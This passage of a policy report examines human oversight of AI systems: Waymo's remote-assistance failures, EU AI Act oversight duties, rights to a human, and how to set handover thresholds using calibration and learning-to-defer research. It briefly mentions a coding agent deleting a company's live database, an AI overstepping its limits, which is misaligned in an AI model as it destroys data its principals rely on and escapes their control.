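This reasoning assumes that the other cars keep moving. A San Francisco resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos had crowded the intersection outside his apartment and his Uber driver had to swerve through them to pick him up. Once a few cars block an intersection, the traffic behind them stops too, and it may include an ambulance, more robotaxis, or the crews coming to fetch the stalled cars.

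The disruption caused by a handover, *h* in the simple handover rule, therefore rose during the day. At noon a handover took a few seconds of a passenger's time, but by early evening it could also block a fire engine. The cars should have had a higher threshold for requesting help as the queue grew, but they kept requesting confirmation as if replies would be prompt.

It also matters where a car stops. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a traffic lane while it waits for help, in a way a human driver wouldn't, should arguably count as Level 3. Waymo's cars can pull over if they lose contact with the assistants. But on December 20 many of them presumably still had a connection but got no answer, so they stayed where they were. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes a broader rule, under which the company's driverless trucks make a safe maneuver, such as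 pulling off the freeway, if an assistant doesn't respond for any reason. A time limit on waiting would have cleared some of San Francisco's intersections, though a car can pull over only if it has a clear path and somewhere to stop.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have problems. By Waymo's timeline, the company took 55 minutes to do so. Koopman also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, which could bring down the mobile network as well and leave remote assistants unable to help, however many there were.

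### Waymo's remedy: fewer questions

Waymo responded mainly by making its cars request confirmation less often. It had introduced the requests as a precaution when it had few cars, and it says they worked well in smaller outages. Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout. A car's detection of a dark signal there is more likely to be correct, so the car can treat the intersection as a four-way stop without requesting confirmation. Waymo also has an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff can react sooner.

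This is better than only hiring more assistants, who would have nothing to do on most days. But its effect on safety depends on how often the assistants used to prevent a real mistake, which Waymo hasn't published. If they said "go" 999 times out of 1,000, little is lost by not asking them.

The remedy is also specific to power cuts. The alert Waymo describes counts only questions about traffic signals, but wildfire smoke or a faulty software update could cause just as many questions about something else. Zoox, a rival robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. That protects against a surge from any cause, provided Zoox acts before the cars get stuck.

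At a city hearing in March, Waymo's representatives apologized and said they had improved staffing for major incidents, but they couldn't say how many people they had added, KQED reports. Starting in July 2026, a California law requires robotaxi companies to have a person answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds.

### Austin: a wrong answer

On January 12, 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on a street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so drivers in both directions had to wait. The first vehicle to stop was an empty Waymo car coming the other way.

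According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, three other cars passed the bus before the Waymo sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before the assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it did the same. There was no crash.

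In this case, an assistant was available to respond to the car's request for help but gave the wrong answer. The car had correctly stopped, and the assistant's answer led it to act illegally. An assistant who glances at a video from another state may be no better than the car at judging such a question. A single error doesn't show how often this happens, and Waymo doesn't publish its assistants' error rate.

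Waymo stresses that its cars can reject advice. This is a safeguard against a bad path, because the car's sensors can detect a cyclist whom the assistant has overlooked. The safeguard is much weaker when the car requests a fact, such as whether the signals are active, because it has little to check the answer against except the images it could not interpret with confidence. As a result, the car accepted a person's answer although its own cameras showed otherwise, which is the reverse of automation bias.

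As in breast screening, one kind of wrong answer can do far more harm than the other. After a wrong "yes", the car waits unnecessarily and a passenger arrives a minute late, but after a wrong "no" it may hit a child. Waymo could let one assistant tell a car to keep waiting, but require a second to agree before the car passes a bus that may be loading. This would take more of the assistants' time, but only for the small share of questions that involve school buses.

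Austin's school district had reported other Waymo cars passing its buses since the start of the school year, and in December 2025 Waymo had issued a recall to update the software. On November 9, 2026, federal regulators opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished the update. The recall concerned cars that slow down or stop for a bus and then pass it, as the one in Austin did. It isn't known how many of these cars had asked an assistant first. If many had, Waymo would need to change what its assistants do as well as what its cars detect.

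### California's freeways: no question at all

In November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped its freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

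Waymo also issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. One was because vehicles entered closed freeway lanes, and the other was because they failed to stay stopped when police officers signaled by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, with no collisions or injuries.

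None of these accounts mentions a request for help. The cars most likely misread the closures without registering enough uncertainty to trigger one, in which case the number and skill of the assistants on duty made no difference. Waymo's assistants don't watch the cars, so nobody at the company could step in. An outside check like Taobao's monitoring programs might have caught some of these errors. Waymo could, for instance, check its cars' routes against the closures that highway agencies announce, though this wouldn't have helped on Highway 280, where the police were improvising.

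Asking a remote assistant might not have helped much either. At 65 mph, a car that waits five seconds for an answer may already be among the cones. Stopping in a freeway lane to wait is also dangerous, because the drivers behind don't expect it. A car can usually stop and wait on a city street, but on a freeway it has to detect the problem early enough to slow down or leave at an exit.

For now, Waymo is dealing with the closed lanes by keeping its cars off freeways. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California. To return, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes. It plans to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car, which brings back the human driver in the setting where remote advice is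 least useful.

### Waymo's crash record and Koopman's criticism

These events are only part of Waymo's safety record. According to McNamara's letter, over its first 127 million miles without a driver, Waymo had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Rivers cites Waymo's latest claim of 95% fewer serious crashes. Waymo calculates these figures itself, but the comparison would have to be off by a factor of ten to erase a 90% reduction.

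However, the crash record leaves out failures such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late, an illegal pass of a school bus, or a drive through a construction zone where workers get out of the way in time. A company could have an excellent crash record and still cause serious problems for a city whenever something unusual happens.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman objects to Waymo's claim that its assistants only give advice. Waymo describes an assistant's answer as "just one additional input" to the car, but Koopman replies that a modern car's accelerator pedal is also just one input to a computer. He argues that an assistant who tells a car what color a traffic light is does part of the driving, and he mentions a reported Waymo mishap in which an assistant did this. He therefore wants answers about the assistants' licenses and who is accountable for their mistakes.

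The school bus incident supports him. The assistant in Michigan did not steer the car, but it drove past the bus because she answered "No." Waymo is right that advice is safer than remote steering, since a car that loses its connection can still drive itself to the curb, but this doesn't settle who is responsible for bad advice.

Koopman argues that the real test is whether the car and the assistant are safe enough together. Waymo does rather well on that test. Its crash record covers both, because assistants were answering questions throughout those 127 million miles. His criticism is stronger on accountability and on rare days such as December 20, which hardly affect an average over so many miles.

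### Senator Markey's report

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, sent questions about remote assistance to seven self-driving companies. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, presents the results. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants help. Waymo was the only one with assistants abroad, and the only one where a substantial share of assistants had no US driver's license. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and no federal standard limits them. Tesla's assistants can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Markey's office also questions the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, citing the school bus in Austin.

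In March 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey announced that he was preparing a bill with standards for where remote assistants work, what qualifications they need, how long the network delay may be and what companies must report (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He also asked the federal road safety agency to investigate.

The rules on location and delay would probably have changed little in the events so far. The assistant who gave the wrong answer was in Michigan, and Waymo told San Francisco's supervisors that its assistants' location had played no part in what happened during the blackout. The report cites research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, which is a good reason to limit delays for Tesla's remote driving. But an extra tenth of a second matters little when a car has already stopped to wait for an assistant's answer. In San Francisco, cars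 were stuck for minutes because no assistant was free.

Requiring a US license makes more sense, because an assistant who answers questions about American school buses should know American traffic rules. Waymo says it trains its overseas staff in local road rules, so a license might add only a little.

Reporting would help the most. A city deciding how many robotaxis to accept needs to know how often the cars request help, how long they wait for an answer at the worst times and how often the answers are wrong. Waymo argues that such figures would reveal trade secrets to its competitors. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported on January 9 that the company had said the same about the stalled cars in San Francisco. Waymo published the number of stops three weeks later.

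Markey's list, as announced, doesn't include a limit on how long a car may block a lane while it waits for an answer. That limit would have been the most relevant standard for San Francisco. A company could meet it with more assistants, fewer questions or cars that pull over by themselves, and regulators could test compliance by simulating a blackout.

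## The European Union's rule on human oversight, and other legal rights to a human

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design most "high-risk" AI systems, whether they sort job applications or read mammograms, so that people can oversee them effectively. No company has to comply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the requirement until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

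Article 14 relies on an overseer inside the organization that uses the AI. Other laws give the affected person a right to reach a human, which helps only if she knows something has gone wrong.

### Which systems count as high-risk

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, describes four levels of risk. The law bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and leaves most AI unregulated. The two levels in between cover systems that mainly have to be disclosed as AI, and high-risk systems, to which the duties on human oversight apply.

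A system can be high-risk because it is used for a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as scoring exams, sorting CVs, rating people's credit or deciding who gets public benefits. A developer can avoid the label if the system poses no significant risk to anyone's health, safety or rights, but has to document that assessment.

An AI system is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, and product law requires an outside body to assess that product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which predate the July amendments, give the example of AI that times the closing of lift doors. It may count as a safety component even if its developer only wants the lift to run efficiently, because a malfunction could injure someone. Purely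 financial losses and minor declines in service don't count as dangers in this sense.

The draft guidelines treat lane assistance in cars as a possible safety component, because a car that steers unexpectedly could crash. But most of the Act doesn't apply directly to certain products, including vehicles and now machinery, so Article 14 itself would not bind a robotaxi company in Europe. The EU intends to write matching requirements into the rules for those products instead.

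### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 puts the main duty on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
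- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state".

The item on automation bias is weaker than it may look, because people can be aware of a bias and still be swayed by it. In the diagnostic trial in Pakistan, training in AI didn't fully protect the doctors from flawed advice. A provider could satisfy the item's wording with a training video and an on-screen warning.

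The stop button raises a different problem, because San Francisco's blackout showed that a state can be safe for one car but hazardous when dozens of cars enter it at once. A provider that takes the requirement seriously would have to define a state that is safe for all copies of its system together.

The Act requires human oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and the provider identifies suitable measures. It doesn't require a person to approve every output, which is sensible because that would cause the same fatigue as Claude Code's permission prompts. But the rule leaves a lot open. A regulator might accept Vara's monitoring program as oversight of the mammograms its AI clears, or might require somebody to look at a sample of them.

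The European Commission's *Article 26* adds duties for the deployer, the organization that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. They need authority because recognizing an error isn't enough to correct it, as Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada showed. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or rights.

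*EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites specialists in AI governance who said that oversight isn't a complete solution and depends on whether the overseer can tell when something is wrong. Even a capable overseer needs time, but Article 26 leaves deployers free to organize their own resources and doesn't limit how many cases one person may handle. A welfare office could give a well-trained employee 50 automated decisions a day to check, or 5,000. The duty to provide "necessary support" arguably rules out 5,000, but a regulator or court would have to establish that.

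### Two people for a face match

The strictest requirement in Article 14 concerns remote biometric identification, in which software identifies a person by comparing, for example, their face on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The reason given in the Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes, is the serious consequences of a wrong match.

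Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If two reviewers err independently, only one false match in 100 gets past both, but if the second always follows the first, the rate is still one in ten. The word "separately" is therefore important, but separate reviews can't make the errors fully independent, because a lookalike the software wrongly matched will probably mislead both reviewers too. The preamble also allows one of the two to be the person operating the system, who has already seen its result.

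The two-person check doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these settings can lead to someone losing their freedom, so the exception removes the second reviewer where an error could do the most harm. When police run such software on recorded footage, Article 26 still forbids them to make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on its output, so at least one person has to form a judgment.

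### When the rules start to apply

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, changed when Articles 14 and 26 apply but not their wording. The articles now apply to the uses listed in Annex III from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028.

One of the main reasons the EU gave was that technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management. Developers therefore still lack an agreed technical description of effective oversight.

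Many systems will not have to comply by these dates, because a system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. Selling a single unit before then also exempts later copies of the same model. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design has not changed. But a private clinic could buy an unchanged 2028 model years later without the protection of Article 14. Most AI products change often enough to lose the exemption eventually, but the rule gives companies a reason to delay major improvements.

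It is also uncertain how fully the Act will apply to medical AI. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, reports that the Act's duties add to those in existing medical device law. Under the July amendments, the Commission can limit some of the Act's duties, including Article 14, where product law already gives equivalent protection. It has until August 2027 to specify those cases.

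The amendments also softened a general duty to train staff. Organizations that develop or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", but now they only have to support staff in developing it and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stricter requirement that high-risk systems have competent overseers remains.

### The right to contest an automated decision

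The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has given people a right to a human since May 2018. Article 22 generally bars organizations from making a decision about a person based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her. They may do so if a contract makes it necessary, if she explicitly consents or if a law authorizes it. In the first two cases, she can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

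Two rulings from 2023 make it harder for a bank to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on every automated refusal. An appeal court in Amsterdam found that Uber hadn't shown that its staff played more than a symbolic part in deactivating drivers it accused of fraud. In a case involving the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice later ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. On this reasoning, Article 22 can still apply when a loan officer makes the final decision but almost always follows the score.

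Article 22 works best for a person who receives a refusal and knows why it is wrong. If an AI wrongly clears a woman's mammogram, she may well have the same right, since an all-clear can affect her as much as a legal decision, but she has no reason to use it because she does not know about the error.

### The American line from principle to memo

In October 2022 the White House published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of five principles without legal force. The last, "Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback", is that people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favor of a human where appropriate, and to reach a person who can quickly fix a problem. One of its examples is an unemployment benefits system in Colorado that required applicants to have a smartphone to verify their identity. Applicants without one couldn't use the system, so they needed a human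 alternative even if the system never made a mistake.

The Biden administration turned parts of this into requirements for federal agencies in a March 2024 memorandum. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI. These are systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, train and assess the people who operate them, and provide suitable human oversight. They must also give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had a year to adopt these practices.

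M-25-21 kept parts of the Blueprint despite the change of government, but it dropped the option to refuse automated treatment before it begins. An applicant for benefits may therefore have to wait for the AI to fail before a person considers her case. The memorandum covers only the federal government's own use of AI, so private insurers and employers don't have to follow it. It also allows officials to waive its requirements and doesn't by itself give citizens a right they can enforce in court.

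### Laws on reaching a human agent

Spain's customer service law, Law 10/2025, gives customers a right to speak to a person and forbids companies from relying on automated systems alone. It covers large companies and providers of basic services such as electricity. It took effect in December 2025, but companies have until late December 2026 to adapt. They will generally have to answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average. EU rules also let people who buy financial services online ask for a human if the seller uses a chatbot or similar tool. Member states had to apply these rules from June 2026.

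In the United States, comparable measures are mostly proposals. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced in July 2025, would require companies to disclose their use of AI and transfer customers to an agent in the United States on request. Like Senator Markey's planned standards for remote driving assistants, the bill emphasizes the human's location. A customer waiting for a refund probably cares more about how long the transfer takes and whether the agent can issue the refund.

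A right to a human agent is most useful against companies that save money by making their phone numbers hard to find. These laws would have made little difference to Taobao's customers, who already had a worker assigned to every chat, or to Jake Moffatt, who reached several people at Air Canada.

### How the rules would treat the cases

The table assumes that each system operated in the EU and that all the postponed rules already applied.

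| Case | Does Article 14 apply? | Other right to a human |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent answering shoppers | No | Human agent on request, in Spain |
| Coding agent writing shop software | No | None |
| Coding agent deleting a live database | No | None |
| AI clearing mammograms | Yes, as a medical device | Perhaps GDPR, if no radiologist reads the image |
| AI renewing prescriptions | Probably, if medical device law requires outside assessment | GDPR, if the AI decides alone |
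| Chatbot advising a doctor on a diagnosis | Only if its developer intends it for such medical use | Usually none, because the doctor decides |
| Robotaxi asking for remote help | Only through future vehicle rules | None |
| Software matching faces to a database | Yes, often with two reviewers | Depends on who uses it and for what |

Practice may differ from the prescription row, since an operator can promise more than the law requires. For example, Utah's agreement with Doctronic lets patients ask for a doctor at any point.

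The chatbot row shows how much a developer's duties depend on the system's purpose. A hospital's diagnostic software and a general chatbot could give a doctor the same wrong answer about the same patient, but if only the hospital's software is a medical device, only its developer has to help the doctor recognize its limits. The doctor probably needs that help more with the chatbot, because nobody designed it for diagnosis.

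Whether a system's mistakes can be undone hardly affects whether the law classes it as high-risk. Article 14 wouldn't have covered the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. A program that sorts CVs is normally high-risk, even if the employer keeps every application and could reread the rejected ones before filling the job. The law has good reasons to protect job applicants, who may never learn that a program rejected them. But a company that assigned human overseers by legal category alone would have someone oversee the CV program and no one oversee an agent that can delete its database.

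Time also matters less in the law than in driving. Article 14 requires that a person be able to override or stop a system, but it sets no minimum time that the person must be given to do so. A provider should consider the available time as part of the "context of use", but the categories don't distinguish decisions that can wait for days from those that must be made within five seconds.

Spain's law is more exact about capacity than the AI Act. Its three-minute rule gives a company a figure to staff for, while the AI Act would allow a competent, well-trained overseer to have a queue of 300 cases unless someone showed that this made oversight ineffective. The Spanish figure is an average, so a company may meet it despite a bad hour like the one Waymo had in San Francisco.

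Lawmakers had a reason to choose sectors and purposes, because a law based only on properties such as reversibility would leave companies unsure whether it covered them. A company can tell in advance whether it sells CV software, but reversibility can change overnight if someone turns off a backup. A better law would still use sectors and purposes to determine who has duties, but would also require those organizations to document how long an error can go unnoticed, how they would undo it and how many cases their staff can handle at the busiest times.

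### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules like Article 14 can do harm even when organizations follow them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some stressed that officials could overrule the algorithm, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful".

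He argues that these policies provide little protection because people are generally bad at overseeing algorithms. They defer to wrong advice, override good advice and struggle to judge an algorithm's quality. He also argues that the policies make it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm, since an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the human who has the last word. If the algorithm then wrongly cuts off someone's benefits, the agency can blame the caseworker who approved the decision, and the officials who bought the system escape responsibility.

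The evidence for the first step is strong where people must judge an output quickly and with little independent information, as with Claude Code's permission prompts. But Green's conclusion is too broad if it covers all oversight. The radiologists in Sweden's breast screening trial were willing to overrule the AI. They were experts and could form their own view from the image.

It is harder to test whether oversight rules lead agencies to adopt worse systems, because nobody can observe what an agency would have bought without the rule. But the incentive exists, because a vendor whose system wrongly flags one family in 20 for fraud can sell it more easily as "decision support" than as a fully automated system, even if caseworkers approve nearly everything it flags.

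Green proposes institutional oversight rather than removing the human. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and present evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the plan. This puts the burden of proof on the people who choose the system, who have more power to fix it than a busy caseworker does.

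The AI Act includes only part of this. Providers must assess high-risk systems before selling them, and many public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using them. But among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies, so the developer of a program that decides who gets housing benefit assesses the program's compliance itself. Public approval would be stricter but slow, and a review before launch can't show whether the overseers will still be paying attention a year later.

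Another reply to Green is to keep the overseer but require proof that she catches errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes how hard it is to choose between checklists, which are simple but may reveal little about whether oversight works, and experiments, which take more resources and have to fit each setting. A checklist can confirm that a caseworker took a course and has an override button, but only a test can show whether she presses it when the algorithm is wrong. Since Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", regulators could reasonably ask for such tests without a new law. They should start with systems whose errors the affected person can't detect.

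Appeal has an advantage over both prior review and a better overseer when the affected person can detect the error. A mother may lose her housing benefit because the program counted her ex-husband's income. She knows that he moved out in March, but the caseworker may not. She also has a much stronger reason to check the decision than someone who reads 200 a day. Even if her appeal fails, she may accept the result more readily after a person has listened to her and explained it.

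An appeal may still not help her, because the official who hears it may trust the program as much as the first official did. Even a successful appeal won't help if the correction takes six weeks and the rent is due on Friday. The office should therefore keep paying her while it reviews the case, unless there is strong evidence of fraud. It should also publish how many people appeal and how many win. If 40% win, the caseworkers are probably missing a lot of errors, though people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. If almost nobody appeals, the decisions may be good, or people may not know that a program was involved. Article 26 will require deployers to tell them this starting in December 2027.

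## Setting thresholds, staffing and testing a fallback

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight that suits the risks, but it mostly leaves companies to work out how much that is. They should do so for each action and not for a whole industry, because the same AI system can take both harmless and dangerous actions. A company could follow these steps:

1. List every action the AI system can take, including those that its passwords and keys allow but nobody intends.
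2. Estimate what an error in each action would cost, and how likely someone is to notice and undo it in time.
3. Make the worst errors easier to undo, for instance by delaying deletions.
4. Set a handover threshold for each action.
5. Work out how many cases people would then have to handle, on a bad day as well as an ordinary one.
6. Test whether those people catch and correct errors.
7. Revise the estimates when the model, the staff or the task changes.

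Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent decide on $200 refunds and close customers' accounts, and passing a case to a worker costs $5. In the simple handover rule, *C* is the cost of an error that nobody catches at the handover stage. If someone may still correct the error later, *C* is the average *ru* + (1 − *r*)*f*. Here *r* is the chance that the error is corrected in time, *u* is the cost if it is, and *f* is the cost if it isn't. The figures below are invented, and the thresholds assume the worker never errs.

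| Action | Chance of correction (*r*) | Cost if corrected (*u*) | Cost if not (*f*) | Average cost (*C*) | Threshold (*h*/*C*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a refund | 0.9 | $10 | $200 | $29 | 0.17 |
| Grant a refund | 0.1 | $10 | $200 | $181 | 0.03 |
| Close an account, with 30 days to restore it | 0.95 | $20 | $2,000 | $119 | 0.04 |
| Close an account permanently | 0 | – | $2,000 | $2,000 | 0.0025 |

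Both refund errors involve $200, but the threshold for granting a refund is about six times lower than the threshold for refusing one, because customers rarely complain when they receive money they weren't owed. The cost of a wrong refusal includes the customer's loss, because if the shop counted only its own money, an uncontested wrong refusal would look like a profit.

If the agent wrongly closes 1% of accounts, the shop should have a worker handle every permanent closure. If closed accounts can be restored for 30 days, the shop can leave closures to the agent. For 1,000 closures, the agent's errors would then cost about $1,200, compared with $5,000 for handing the closures to a worker. So it makes sense to look for ways to undo errors before setting thresholds.

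A company rarely knows these costs precisely, but rough estimates are often enough. At an error rate of 1%, doubling or halving any of the four values of *C* wouldn't change who should handle the case. The error rate can be harder to estimate than the costs.

### When a model's confidence misleads

The easiest way to estimate the AI's chance of error is to use the model's own confidence. This works if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Nalisnick and colleagues define calibration relative to a way of grouping cases. Within each group, the model's confidence must equal the average chance that the answer is right.

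The choice of groups matters because an agent can be calibrated overall but not within each group. Suppose the shop's agent reports 90% confidence in every refusal, and 90% of its refusals are right. If half of the refusals concern clothes, where it is right 99% of the time, and half concern electronics, where it is right 81% of the time, its confidence is too low for clothes and too high for electronics. The electronics refusals should go to a worker, because their error rate of 0.19 exceeds the threshold of 0.17. The agent would keep them all, because its reported confidence implies an error rate of only 0.10.

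Many models also answer factual questions when they lack the information and should decline. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, measures this in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with questions that a model may decline to answer. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered only partly or declined.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) puts the rate in late October at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks that model second for factual knowledge. A model can evidently have broad factual knowledge and still be poor at detecting gaps in it.

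The hallucination rate is easy to mistake for the share of answers that are wrong. The published scores make it possible to work out roughly what happens to 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |

Claude Fable 5.2 guesses wrong on more than half of the questions it doesn't get right, but there are few of those. Suppose a company passes the questions in the last column to people, who answer them all correctly. It would pay for 9 handovers and 12 errors with Fable, and for 37 handovers and 5 errors with Carbon. Carbon would be cheaper if an error cost more than about four times as much as a handover, even though it answers fewer questions correctly.

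These error rates are probably much higher than a company would see in ordinary use, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. A company could also set a stricter threshold for Fable instead of relying on the model to decline to answer. But the table shows why the most knowledgeable model isn't always the best one to pair with a human fallback.

Guessing rates can also change abruptly. Carbon's rate nearly triples, from 4% to 11%, when reasoning effort is raised from medium to high. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's higher rate reversed a small part of that improvement. A company should therefore recheck its thresholds after every update, even one that makes the model better overall.

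### Checking the signal against results

A company can also look for signs of uncertainty other than the model's stated confidence. In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) used the length of a model's reasoning, because models tend to write more before answering when a question is hard for them. They tested this on 500 difficult mathematics questions.

Qwen3, a Chinese model, got 2.8% of the questions wrong. Handing a person the 7.5% with the longest reasoning reduced the model's error rate on the rest to about 1%. For every 1,000 questions, 75 would go to a person, and errors would fall from 28 to about 9. Avoiding one error thus took about four handovers, which is worthwhile if an error costs more than about four times as much as a handover.

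The same method did not help OpenAI's o3. The results are also less certain than they look, because 2.8% of 500 questions is only 14 errors, and Zellinger and Thomson assumed that the person would answer instantly and never be wrong. They suggest choosing a person who is accurate on difficult questions, since those are the ones the person will receive. A worker with the best average record may have earned it on easy cases that the AI now handles.

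A signal that works in testing can also stop working. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves when a stricter threshold is sure to improve the accuracy of the cases an AI keeps: no band of confidence can be more accurate than the cases above it. Suppose the shop's agent is right on 95% of refunds at 80–90% confidence but on only 90% of those above that. If a manager raises the threshold from 80% to 90%, the agent will be less accurate on the refunds it keeps.

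Doku distinguishes between uncertainty from missing data and uncertainty from changed circumstances. If the agent has seen few cases like the current one, a simple count gives a useful warning. But if the shop changed its refund policy last week, the agent may have seen thousands of similar cases that are now out of date. In a test on film ratings, where tastes had changed, thresholds based on counts broke the expected pattern as often as random ones. Measuring how much several models disagreed worked better but didn't fully solve the problem.

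The threshold should be tested on cases that the developers didn't use to build the system, including the shop's most recent ones. The shop should sort these cases into bands by confidence and check that accuracy rises from each band to the next.

### Systems that learn when to hand over

The person's chance of error also varies from case to case. In a method called learning to defer, developers train a system on past cases that include both the correct answer and the answer a person gave. The system learns both to answer and to predict when the person would be right. It then passes a case to the person if it predicts that the person is more likely to be right than it is.

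Most systems that defer to a person assume that the person's ability stays the same all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms at a workshop. Their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning, a difference of about 110 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women.

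Mou and colleagues built a system that takes into account the time and whether the person was right on recent handovers. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, instead track how many cases the person has handled. In their model, once the person begins to tire, each handover makes the next one slightly riskier, which favours saving the person's attention for hard cases. The system also keeps the share of cases handed over between a minimum and a maximum.

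No real person worked with either system. The table shows what stood in for one.

| Test | Who played the person | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mou: sorting everyday images | Simulations based on three real annotators | Accuracy rose by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points |
| Mou: the same images | Recorded answers from those annotators, 200 each | Rose by 0.8 to 3.8 points; the smallest gain could be chance |
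| Mou: chest X-rays | Simulations based on a study of tired radiology trainees | Better at separating images with and without a finding |
| Mou: hate speech | Simulations with invented patterns | Rose by 0.9 to 1.4 points |
| Zhang: four sets of images | Simulations with invented ranges of fatigue | Generally beat older methods at every split of the work |

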